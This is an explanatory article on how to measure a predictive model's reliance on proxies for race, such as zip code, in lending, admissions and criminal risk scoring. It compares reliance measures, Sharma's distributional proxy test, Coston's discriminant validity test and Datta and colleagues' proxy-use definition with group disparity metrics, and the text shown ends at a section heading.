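# Measuring a model's reliance on proxies for race, and why the results differ from disparity metrics

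## What is a proxy for race, and what do disparity metrics measure?

A proxy for race is a piece of information about a person, or a combination of pieces, that is statistically associated with race but doesn't state it. Zip code is the usual example. Proxies matter because lenders, insurers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to make decisions about people, and law or ethics often restricts the use of race in those decisions. Researchers call a restricted trait such as race a protected attribute and write it as Z.

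Two kinds of measures help assess whether a model treats racial groups differently even when race is not one of its inputs. Reliance measures record how much a model's outputs change when an analyst alters or removes the race-linked information in its inputs. Disparity metrics compare the model's outcomes or errors between racial groups. The same model can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

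### Why deleting the race column is not enough

Suppose a lender has twenty years of loan records. Each row describes a borrower, with columns (called features) such as income and zip code, and a final column that shows whether the borrower repaid. The lender deletes the race column and trains a model on the rest. Training finds patterns in the remaining columns that predict repayment. If residents of certain zip codes defaulted more often, the model will give lower scores to new applicants from those places, and if mostly Black families live there, the low scores will fall mostly on Black applicants. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a bank applies a criterion that looks neutral but its refusals still harm people of one racial origin.

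Computer scientists call the deletion strategy "fairness through unawareness", and few of them defend it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, say it fails because of "redundant encodings", which are ways of predicting the deleted attribute from the remaining features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and of a browsing history, where many items reveal a trait only in combination. Similarly, Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, point out that each digit of a zip code may carry no information about race by itself, while the digits together carry a good deal.

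Another, more basic reason is that if the outcome is associated with race in the data, any sufficiently accurate model of the outcome will reproduce that association (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*).

The lender could also delete zip code. Sharma (2026), writing from the lending-technology company Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes removal as the typical response when reviewers flag a feature as a proxy, and notes that it hurts predictive performance. It is also unclear where the deleting should stop. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". It lists income and prior arrest alongside zip code among the variables that critics call proxies for race, and a loan decision that ignores income is hard to picture.

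### What people mean by "proxy"

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) is the fullest attempt to sort out the definitions. It compares the sentences "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". Both may describe the same lender, data and model, but the first is about an association between people's zip codes and their race, while the second is about what the model does with zip code. Tschantz finds that some existing definitions are based on statistical dependence, others on causal effect, and others on intention.

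Under the dependence reading, any feature correlated with race is a proxy for it. This definition is easy to test and very broad, since almost any feature of interest will correlate at least weakly with race. The result also depends on which population the analyst chooses. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with the protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated again in Atlanta. If a hiring tool sold worldwide but used mainly in Atlanta relied on this feature, an analyst would find a proxy using Atlanta's population but not the world's.

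Causal definitions of a proxy require more than correlation. One of them, which Tschantz takes from Kilbertus and colleagues, requires that the protected attribute cause the feature, directly or indirectly. Tschantz doubts that this fits ordinary usage. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. The question works well as a proxy for medical bills because good health causes both low bills and willingness to push carts, though neither of those causes the other.

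Other causal readings concern the feature's effect on the model's output, and the result of a test can depend on whether other features are held fixed. Suppose a score is the sum of two features, P and X, and that in the population P always causes X to equal −P. Changing P while holding X fixed changes the score, but if X is allowed to respond, the two changes cancel and the score stays the same. Tschantz reports that some authors conclude from this cancellation that the model does not commit proxy discrimination, while others count P's effect with X held fixed as use of P.

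In its oldest sense, proxy discrimination is intentional. Weerts and colleagues recount that in the United States the term used to mean a human decision-maker choosing a stand-in because of its link to a group. The standard case is redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighborhoods because of their racial makeup. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes the modern version, "masking", in which a company that wants to reject applicants of some ethnicity instead rejects applicants from certain postal codes. It adds that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common than the intentional kind. This seems right for machine learning, where the training procedure selects whatever predicts the outcome and nobody need have thought about race.

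The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson rejects both ends of this range. According to a talk announcement in YFile, York University's news site, she argues that theories based on intentions require too much of the agents involved, while theories based on correlation alone require too little. Tschantz does not choose a single account. He treats the term as a label for a cluster of related concerns, and the label fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they hold more strongly.

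### Capacity and use

Researchers can measure reliance on proxies without settling that dispute, because two of Tschantz's elements can each be tested. Weerts and colleagues built their framework on these two because they needed something a court could apply under European Union law. The first, proxy capacity, is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from a feature, whether or not any model uses the feature. The second, proxy use, is whether the feature, or something the model computes from several features, helps produce the model's output.

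A modern algorithm could very likely predict skin color from photographs of faces, so the photographs have high capacity. But a system trained on them does not necessarily use skin color to reach its result. Weerts and colleagues give two reasons why a model may not use a feature with high capacity. The feature may not help predict the target, or other features may predict it better, in which case a training procedure that penalizes complexity will tend to drop the weaker one. A lender's data can therefore contain a near-perfect predictor of race that has no effect on any loan decision.

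A combination of features may also predict a protected attribute, even if each feature alone predicts it poorly. Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which combine several features and which an auditor will miss by checking one column at a time. Their example of a complex proxy involves a boys' school that later admitted girls. Knowing that someone attended the school reveals little about their sex, because many graduates are women, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be male.

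Testing whether a model uses a proxy requires changing the proxy while keeping everything else fixed. With a simple proxy, the analyst changes the feature, runs the model again and measures the difference in output, which is the feature's influence. Complex proxies are much harder to test. To test whether a model uses skin color in photographs, the analyst would need sets of pictures that differ only in skin color. Explanation maps, which mark the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, do not establish whether the model uses skin color, because the prediction may be sensitive to a patch of face for reasons unrelated to race.

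Even when a feature has the capacity to act as a proxy for race and a model uses it, whether it is a proxy can still be disputed. Tschantz considers a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin variant, used to predict sickle cell anemia. The test result is associated with race and the prediction depends on it, but calling it a proxy for race seems odd because the variant bears on the disease far more directly than race does. He also warns that some training procedures make at least slight use of every feature they receive, so a yes-or-no test for use would flag nearly all features. The size of the effect therefore matters, which is why there is interest in measuring the degree of reliance.

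### The disparity metrics

Disparity metrics measure results without using the model's features. Ŷ is the model's prediction and Y is what actually happened, each either 1 or 0. Z is 1 for one racial group and 0 for another. A prediction of 1 is called "positive", whether it is good news (this applicant will repay) or bad (this defendant will reoffend). P(A | B) is the share of cases with property B that also have property A.

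- Demographic parity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0). This is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the gap is zero.
- False positive rate gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = 0). It compares how often the model wrongly predicts the outcome for people to whom it does not happen.
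- False negative rate gap: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, Z = 0). It compares how often the model misses people to whom the outcome does happen.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = 0) for y = 0 and for y = 1. Both error-rate gaps are then zero. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the condition, also proposed a weaker one, equal opportunity, which asks for equality only at y = 1.
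- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Z = 0). A positive prediction proves correct equally often in both groups.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = 0) for every score s. This is a relative of predictive parity for models that issue a graded score S, and it requires that a given score imply the same likelihood of the outcome in each group.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates most of these with numbers from an invented mortgage example. Its groups are defined by age, but the arithmetic is the same for race. A bank preselects applicants predicted by a model to repay. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 did, so the base rates (the share of each group for whom the outcome is actually true) are 33% and 10%. The table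 compares three classifiers, and its last row is calculated from the counts in the example.

| Experienced / young workers | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preselected | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 30% / 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 26% |
| False negative rate | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Share of those preselected who repaid | 33% / 10% | 54% / 21% | 78% / 23% |

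Classifier A satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but only because it has no predictive value. It selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. Classifier B has some predictive value and equal error rates across groups, but it selects experienced workers at a higher rate. Classifier C has equal selection rates, but its false positive rates differ between groups. None of the three achieves predictive parity.

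Whenever base rates differ, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot all hold. Equalized odds is also incompatible with each of the other two, except in special cases. For example, a lottery satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, but it violates demographic parity because its selection rates equal the groups' differing base rates. Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, but the error rates are then unequal. If the bank preselected 5% of each group, and 80% of those preselected repaid in both, it would miss 88% of the experienced workers who repay and 60% of the young ones.

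The best-known dispute over these metrics concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, since one identity ties the quantities together within any group:

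FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the identity implies that if PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Such a gap can therefore arise from the base rates and the choice of metric, and it does not show which features the tool relied on.

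A model can also satisfy demographic parity while treating groups very unequally. Hamman and Dutta describe a hiring model that accepts only the qualified members of one group and only the unqualified members of the other. If half of each group is qualified, the two acceptance rates are equal.

### What each kind of measure needs

Calculating the demographic parity gap requires only predictions and group labels. Bargh and colleagues consider this one reason the metric is popular in practice, since reliable records of true outcomes are often scarce. Error-rate gaps, equalized odds and predictive parity also require the true outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and Tschantz notes that a parole board's files omit undetected offenses.

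All of these metrics can be computed without the features or any knowledge of how the model works. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and consider this a practical strength, because outsiders often have only the scores. They also use two hypothetical worlds to prove that obliviousness limits what the tests can detect. In the first world, group membership itself helps predict repayment, and the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with a surrogate for race, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which is associated with race, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. They construct numerical versions of these worlds in which outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution. Every disparity metric must therefore have the same value in both, although the first score comes close to racial profiling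 and the second uses neither race nor a surrogate for it.

Reliance measures try to detect that difference, but they also require the features and usually some way to run the model on altered inputs. Query access is enough to test a single feature, but finding a proxy that the model assembles internally can require its code or weights. The analyst also has to know which information is race-linked, which normally requires group labels again. More data does not remove the need for judgment. Hardt and colleagues show that even with the feature values, an analyst cannot tell their two worlds apart without knowing what the features mean or making assumptions about what causes what.

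"Proxy" can also mean an estimate of a person's race, made when nobody recorded it. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) defines a "proxy model" as a function that predicts race from correlated facts such as name and place of residence. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, call the predicted race "proxy race" and explain that auditors use it because they need group labels, but US law generally bars creditors from collecting race for loans other than mortgages. "Imputed race" is a clearer name. A single audit can involve both kinds of proxy, as when an applicant's address is used by the credit model being audited and also to estimate the applicant's race for the audit.

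## How much do a model's inputs and scores reveal about race?

The most direct way to look for proxies is to measure how closely each of a model's features, on its own, tracks race. Many US lenders do this before they approve a model. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the practice. Reviewers typically ask first whether a feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and then whether it is "highly correlated" with race or another protected attribute. Lenders often keep lists of green features that modelers may use, yellow features that need further analysis and red features that modelers may not use. Each lender decides for itself what counts as highly correlated, because regulators have specified neither a measure nor a cutoff.

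These checks concern proxy capacity, which depends on the data and not on any model. The choice of measure strongly affects which features go on the red list.

### Correlation, mutual information and prediction

Correlation is the simplest measure. An analyst codes membership of a racial group as 1 and non-membership as 0, then calculates the correlation coefficient between that code and a feature. The coefficient ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 (or −1) for a perfect one. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), economists calculated correlations for 312 items that the credit bureau TransUnion derives from people's credit records, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. Most had little or no correlation with race. None of the 19 items in the Fed's own credit-scoring model had a correlation with race above 0.1. However,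 several items that reflect the length of a person's credit history were closely correlated with age.

A model's input or score can reveal a lot about race even when its correlation with race is low. Suppose the members of a racial group have incomes near the middle of the range, while everyone else's incomes are spread evenly above and below. Income then reveals a lot about who belongs to the group, but the correlation is near zero because the relationship isn't linear.

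Mutual information doesn't have this problem. It measures how much uncertainty about race disappears once the analyst knows the feature:

I(X; Z) = Σ P(x, z) × log [ P(x, z) / (P(x) × P(z)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a feature value x and a group z. The ratio compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if feature and group were independent. If they are independent, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. The formula works for relationships of any shape and for categories with no natural order, such as countries.

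Weerts and colleagues applied a version of this measure that runs from 0 to 1 to UCI Adult, a public extract of 1994 US census data covering 48,842 people. The strongest candidate proxy for race was country of origin, which scored 0.094, and the strongest for sex was relationship to the householder, which scored 0.271. They also tabulated the counts and found that two of the relationship values identify sex almost perfectly. Of 19,716 people listed as "Husband", only one was female, and of 2,331 listed as "Wife", only three were male. The feature's overall score is still modest because other values, such as "Own-child", include both sexes.

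Similarly, in the table for race, all 23 people from Laos are in the Asian and Pacific Islander category. Weerts and colleagues are more cautious about this case because the number is small and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to presume that each country has a single ethnic origin.

Both measures normally take one feature at a time. To find out what several features reveal together, the analyst can train a second model to predict race from them and see how well it does. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one in service, so that the second model can pick up any combinations of features the first could. Analysts often grade such a predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen group member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

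Features can reveal much more about race in combination than they do individually. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, cite a finding by Talia Gillis that the variables in federal mortgage data together predict race better than zip code does. Gillis concluded that regulators should stop trying to eliminate individual proxies and measure a model's outcomes instead, but measuring outcomes doesn't show what the model relies on.

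### How an average misses a revealing value

Correlation, mutual information and AUC all summarize a feature over the whole population, so a value that few people have barely affects these measures, even if it reveals those people's race.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to some group. A yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 100 applicants, 83 of whom are group members. Anyone who sees a "yes" can be fairly confident about the applicant's group. But 1,917 of the 2,000 members have a "no", like nearly everyone else, and the correlation between the feature and the group is only 0.16.

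Sharma simulated a case close to this one. The table shows three artificial features, each with a region in which about 83% of people belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. In the first, membership rises steadily with the feature. In the second, membership is high in a single slice containing a tenth of the records and low everywhere else. The third is the rare "yes". The last column gives the estimated share of members in the most revealing region.

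| Feature | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC | Share in most revealing region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Local pocket | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Rare value | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

A reviewer using a cutoff on correlation or AUC would flag the first feature and miss the other two. Mutual information is better at detecting the pocket but almost entirely misses the rare value.

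### The distributional proxy test

Sharma's remedy, published in November 2026, is to look at the most revealing part of a feature instead of the average. The "distributional proxy test" handles one feature and one group at a time:

1. Divide the feature into regions. For a categorical feature, each value is a region. For a numeric one, the analyst can cut the records into, say, ten slices of equal size.
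2. In each region, estimate the share of people who belong to the group.
3. Take the highest of these shares.
4. Compare it with a threshold T. If the share is at least T, the feature counts as a proxy for that group.

The threshold depends on two quantities:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the analyst requires, measured as how many times more common a region's values must be among group members than among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Learning that the person falls in the region multiplies those odds by B, and T is the result expressed as a share.

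With B = 19 and a group that is half the population, the odds of membership rise from 1:1 to 19:1, so T is 0.95. For a group that is 9.6% of the population, the odds rise from about 0.106:1 to about 2:1, so T is about 0.67. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be much harder to reach for small groups than for large ones. To expose a group that is 3% of the population, a region would have to be 614 times as common among members as among non-members, compared with only 4.75 times for a group that is 80%.

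The size of the regions also matters. If one region holds everybody, its share is π and no feature fails, but if each region holds one person, some region has a share of 100% and every feature fails. Smaller regions catch smaller pockets but produce more false alarms. Taking the maximum adds to the false alarms because it favors regions whose share is high by chance. Sharma therefore compares T with a cautious lower estimate of the share and, on the Adult data, excludes values with fewer than 30 records.

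The table below shows the results for race on that dataset, with B = 19. Each percentage in the last column is the share of people with the listed country of origin who belong to the group.

| Group | Share of records | T | Values that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.5% | 0.99 | None |
| Black | 9.6% | 0.67 | Haiti (96%), Jamaica (92.5%) |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 0.38 | Nine countries or regions, from Japan (58%) to Vietnam (98%) |
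| American Indian | 1.0% | 0.16 | None |
| Other | 0.8% | 0.14 | Ecuador (27%), Dominican Republic (20%) |

Mutual information ranks these values badly. For the Asian and Pacific Islander group, the United States scores highest of any country, although only 1% of people listed under it belong to the group. It scores highly because so many people are listed under it and because being listed there makes membership less likely. For the Black group, being unmarried scores about twice as high as coming from Jamaica, although only 22% of unmarried people are Black.

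The test seems to do what Sharma designed it to do, but its results need careful reading. People from Haiti and Jamaica account for about 170 of the roughly 4,700 Black people in the data, or less than 4%. For the rest, no single feature value is nearly as revealing. The test also counts being from the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the "Other" group, although four out of five people from that country are not in the group. The evidence is strong relative to a tiny starting share, which is what B measures, but it falls well short of the near-certain link that Weerts and colleagues think a court would want.

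Much also depends on B, which the lender chooses. Sharma's second example, with census data from California, uses B = 3, which sets the threshold at 28%. Educational attainment then counts as a proxy for the category "some other race", because at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma belong to it. At B = 19 the threshold would be 72%, and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests that lenders look for reference points among features that reviewers already accept and whose distributions differ between racial groups, such as credit scores. This would make a lender's decisions consistent, but it would also build past decisions into the standard.

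When a feature fails, Sharma proposes altering it instead of removing it. A second model uses the other features to learn a correction for each person that spreads group members out, so they no longer concentrate in one region. In the California example, removing education lowered an income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjusted feature avoided 51% to 89% of that loss at the settings that appreciably reduced education's proxy capacity.

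Upstart, the lending company where Sharma works, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The tests use simulated and public data, so other researchers can check them, but none of the data comes from loan applications. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features. Several features can each stay below T and still reveal race together, as Gillis found in the mortgage data. The threshold also needs a correction when a lender has only imputed race.

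### Definitions that also depend on the outcome

The measures so far leave out the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Under another approach, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts that outcome because of its link with race.

*Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), by Federal Reserve economists, takes this approach to credit scoring. It describes the concern as a variable that predicts repayment only because it is a surrogate for group membership, and not within a group. To test for this, the analyst estimates the model again in a "demographically neutral environment", either by using only one racial group's records or by controlling for race. A feature that worked purely as a proxy will stop predicting repayment, while one that worked partly as a proxy will get a different weight, which the Federal Reserve calls a "differential effect".

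Avery and colleagues found little or no evidence of such effects for race, but they did find them for age, and traced them to one item, the average age of the accounts on a person's credit record. The Fed's model has three scorecards, each of which scores people from 0 to 100. In the 2007 report, dropping this item raised average scores on the scorecard for people with clean records by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants.

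The lender Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a similar method, which produces a "normalized proxy score". The score compares how well a variable predicts default or early repayment among all applicants with how well it does so within one demographic group. A high score means the variable still predicts well within the group, while a low score means it loses most of its predictive power there and may be a proxy.

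Upstart illustrates the idea with first names. A model might learn that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were the most common baby names of the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica were the most common of the 1990s, so the names are a proxy for age. Among people of the same age, the difference in repayment disappears. Upstart compares the scores with "empirically derived thresholds", but does not give their values.

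An input can be a proxy under these definitions but pass Sharma's test, or fail the test without being a proxy under these definitions. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and 20% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones default. Of these applicants, 60% of the Black ones and 40% of the white ones shop at a particular store, and within each group, the store's customers default at the same rate as other applicants. Overall, 16% of its customers default, compared with 14% of other applicants. Shopping there therefore slightly predicts default, but only because it is correlated with race, which makes it a proxy under the Fed's definition and Upstart's. It easily passes Sharma's test with B = 19, because 60% of the store's customers are Black and the threshold is 95%.

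Suppose a second store attracts 38% of the Black applicants and 2% of the white ones, and its customers are twice as likely to default as other applicants of the same race. Its customers are 95% Black, so it fails Sharma's test. But it predicts default just as well within each group, so it is not a proxy under the other definitions.

Sharma objects that the Fed's definition makes a feature's status depend on the prediction task, so the same feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud. The definition also doesn't count a feature as a proxy if it has some predictive power of its own, however strongly it is associated with race. Both seem to be fair objections to using the definition to measure what a feature reveals about race. They are less persuasive if the concern is why a feature helps the model, which Sharma's test does not address.

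In a linear model like the Fed's, each feature has one weight, and the analyst can see whether it changes. Kumar and colleagues point out that more complex models have no agreed measure of how much a single feature contributes to prediction. Some researchers measure how sensitive the output is to the feature, others how much accuracy the feature adds, and others its contribution alongside every possible subset of the remaining features. The Fed's finding on race is therefore reassuring about one linear model built on credit records from 2003 and 2004, but it is weak evidence about a modern lender's model.

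### Does the score predict race better than the outcome?

An analyst can also ask how much the model's output reveals about race. Some association is almost unavoidable when the outcome is associated with race, so it is hard to decide how much association is too much.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes the relative standard that a score should predict the outcome it was built for better than it predicts race. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire has "discriminant validity" if it doesn't measure things it isn't meant to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression.

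The test uses a finished score and a set of people whose outcomes and race are known. On part of the data, the analyst fits one curve that converts the score into a probability of the intended outcome, and another that converts it into a probability of belonging to a racial group. Coston calls this step calibration, but it is different from the fairness condition of that name. On the rest of the data, the analyst calculates each person's loss for the outcome prediction and for the race prediction. This is usually log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the prediction gave to the person's actual outcome or race. Log loss is small for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones.

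The analyst then compares the losses person by person. If there are several intended outcomes, the analyst ranks race and those outcomes for each person, from best predicted to worst. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts race at least as well as it predicts the intended outcomes. If the data are sufficiently unlikely under that hypothesis, the analyst rejects it, which establishes the score's discriminant validity with respect to race.

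Coston's main example is a model for law school admissions. It uses only a student's score on the LSAT (the admissions test) and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

The model showed discriminant validity for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four targets for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%. It did not show discriminant validity for race, coded as white or non-white, which was the best predicted target for 91% of people. Coston also tried adversarial training, in which a second network tries to recover race from the model's internal representation and the model learns to prevent it. The resulting model did not show discriminant validity for race either. Both models would have passed without the calibration step.

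The race result is weaker evidence than it looks because 93% of the people in the data are white. If a score were pure noise, calibrating it to race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and the loss for each white person would be 0.07. Calibrating it to above-median grades would give everyone a 50% chance of having them, and everyone's loss would be 0.69. So 93% of people would have a lower loss for race than for grades, even though the score revealed nothing about race. The average gap in loss would be about 0.44, compared with the gap of 0.50 that Coston reports between grades and race.

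An additional check in Coston's paper suggests that calibration does not remove the effect of such imbalances, although Coston argues that it does. When the forbidden target is a family income in the top category, which covers about 8% of people, the model has an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Yet after calibration it predicts income with a lower loss than grades for 92% of people, and the test fails. Because 92% is also the share of people outside the top category, the noise score would have done equally well. The problem probably did not arise for gender because the split between men and women is much closer to even.

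The AUC is a better measure here because it does not depend on how common each target is. The original model's AUC is 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for final grades and 0.76 for passing the bar. Test scores and grades therefore reveal a lot about race in this dataset, although many records are missing, particularly for non-white applicants. Adversarial training lowered the AUC for race to 0.64, about the same as for the acceptable outcomes, but the test did not detect this large improvement.

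Coston also examined the COMPAS risk scores. The intended outcome was rearrest within two years, and the forbidden targets were being Black and being under 25. The three AUCs are close, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. For age the test clearly failed to establish validity, though under-25s are a minority of the defendants and the same caution about imbalance applies. For race the score narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston had lowered the threshold from 0.05 because running two tests raises the risk of a false pass. However, an appendix lists the same comparison as a pass with a p-value near zero. This evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion about race in either direction.

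A pass would have had limited meaning anyway. Rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending, because many crimes go undetected and police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same conduct. A score could predict rearrest better than race and still reproduce those differences in arrests. The data also leave out defendants kept in detention, although courts use such scores to decide whom to detain.

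Coston treats a failure to establish validity as inconclusive. The test limits the chance of passing a score that predicts race at least as well as it predicts the outcome, but not the chance of failing a valid score, which will often happen when there are too few records. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the score still fails, reconsidering what to predict before adjusting the model. But more data will not help when the failure comes from an imbalance like the one in the admissions data.

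### Revealing features that a model ignores

The tests on inputs do not involve a model. Upstart considers this an advantage of its proxy score, because the screen can catch a variable that a model does not use now but might learn to use later. Because the tests do not involve a model, a feature can also fail every test in this section and have no effect on any decision.

This may be fairly common for rare values, since a training procedure has few records of them to learn from. Sharma tests for rare values because a sufficiently complex model can use one to separate people. The test cannot show whether a particular model does so.

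Coston's test uses the model's output, but it does not show why that output is associated with race. The admissions model had only two inputs, LSAT score and undergraduate grades, and the test cannot show whether the association comes mainly from one of them or from the combination. To find out, an analyst has to change one input and see how the model's score changes.

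## Which parts of a model both track race and change its output?

Changing one input at a time can miss a proxy that a model builds partway through its calculation, by combining features or sorting their values into groups. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find such proxies by treating the model as a program made up of smaller calculations. The program has proxy use of race if the result of one of these intermediate calculations is strongly associated with race and changing that result changes the program's output.

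### Four lending rules

Datta and colleagues explain the definition with a bank that decides who gets a home loan. The bank knows each applicant's zip code and how interested they are in a loan. Zip codes w1 and w2 are mostly white, b1 and b2 are mostly Black, and interest is independent of race. The bank could follow any of four rules:

- **Explicit use:** accept white applicants and deny Black ones.
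- **Inferred use:** accept applicants from w1 and w2 and deny those from b1 and b2.
- **No use:** accept applicants from w1 and b1, which might be suburbs, and deny those from w2 and b2.
- **Masked use:** in w1 and w2, accept only applicants with high interest. In b1 and b2, accept only applicants with low interest.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants are spread evenly over the four zip codes, each zip code has applicants of only one race, and half of each group has high interest in a loan. Under masked use, the bank makes offers to the 250 white applicants with high interest and the 250 Black applicants with low interest. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But applicants with low interest are less likely to take a loan, and if none of them did, every borrower would be white.

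The paper's text loosely describes this rule as offering loans to the white population and also to people with low interest. Taken literally, that rule would approve every white applicant and half of the Black applicants, so the racial disparity in approvals would be visible. The decision tree in the paper's figure matches the rule given here.

The table compares the four rules, using the association and influence measures explained below.

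| Rule | Approved, white / Black | Calculation tested | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 100% / 0% | Is the applicant white? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred use | 100% / 0% | Is the zip code w1 or w2? | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use | 50% / 50% | Is the zip code w1 or b1? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked use | 50% / 50% | Is the zip code w1 or w2? | 1 | 0.5 |

Approval rates cannot distinguish masked use from no use. The intermediate calculation can.

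### Measuring association and influence

Datta and colleagues measure association with normalized mutual information:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the result of the intermediate calculation and Z is race. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty; a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X once race is known, H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about race once X is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if X and race are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

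The measure counts both how well a feature predicts race and how well race predicts the feature, so it picks out the part of a feature that tracks race rather than the whole feature. In the bank example, zip code determines race, but knowing race still leaves two possible zip codes, so the association between race and the full zip code is only 0.5. The association between race and whether the zip code is either w1 or w2 is 1.

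For influence, the formula is:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ]

Here p₁ is the intermediate calculation, p₂ is the rest of the program, and x and x′ are two people drawn at random. The analyst runs the program for x, then runs it again for x with p₁'s result replaced by its result for x′. Influence is the probability that the decision changes. Under masked use, x′ lives in the other kind of zip code half the time, and every such swap reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5, the maximum for an evenly split yes-or-no calculation.

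The analyst then chooses two thresholds, ε and δ. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of race if it contains an intermediate calculation with an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The paper's formal definition (Definition 9) applies the association condition to the whole program, p, instead of the intermediate calculation, p₁. This must be a misprint, because the paper's search algorithm tests p₁. As printed, the definition would miss the masked program that motivated it, because that program's output has no association with race.

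Lowering ε to 0.5 or less would flag the harmless no-use program as well as the masked one, because the zip code is one of the values inside the no-use program and has an association and an influence of 0.5 each. With 100 equally populated zip codes instead of four, the association would fall to 0.15, which is still above the thresholds an analyst might want to use.

### Searching the program

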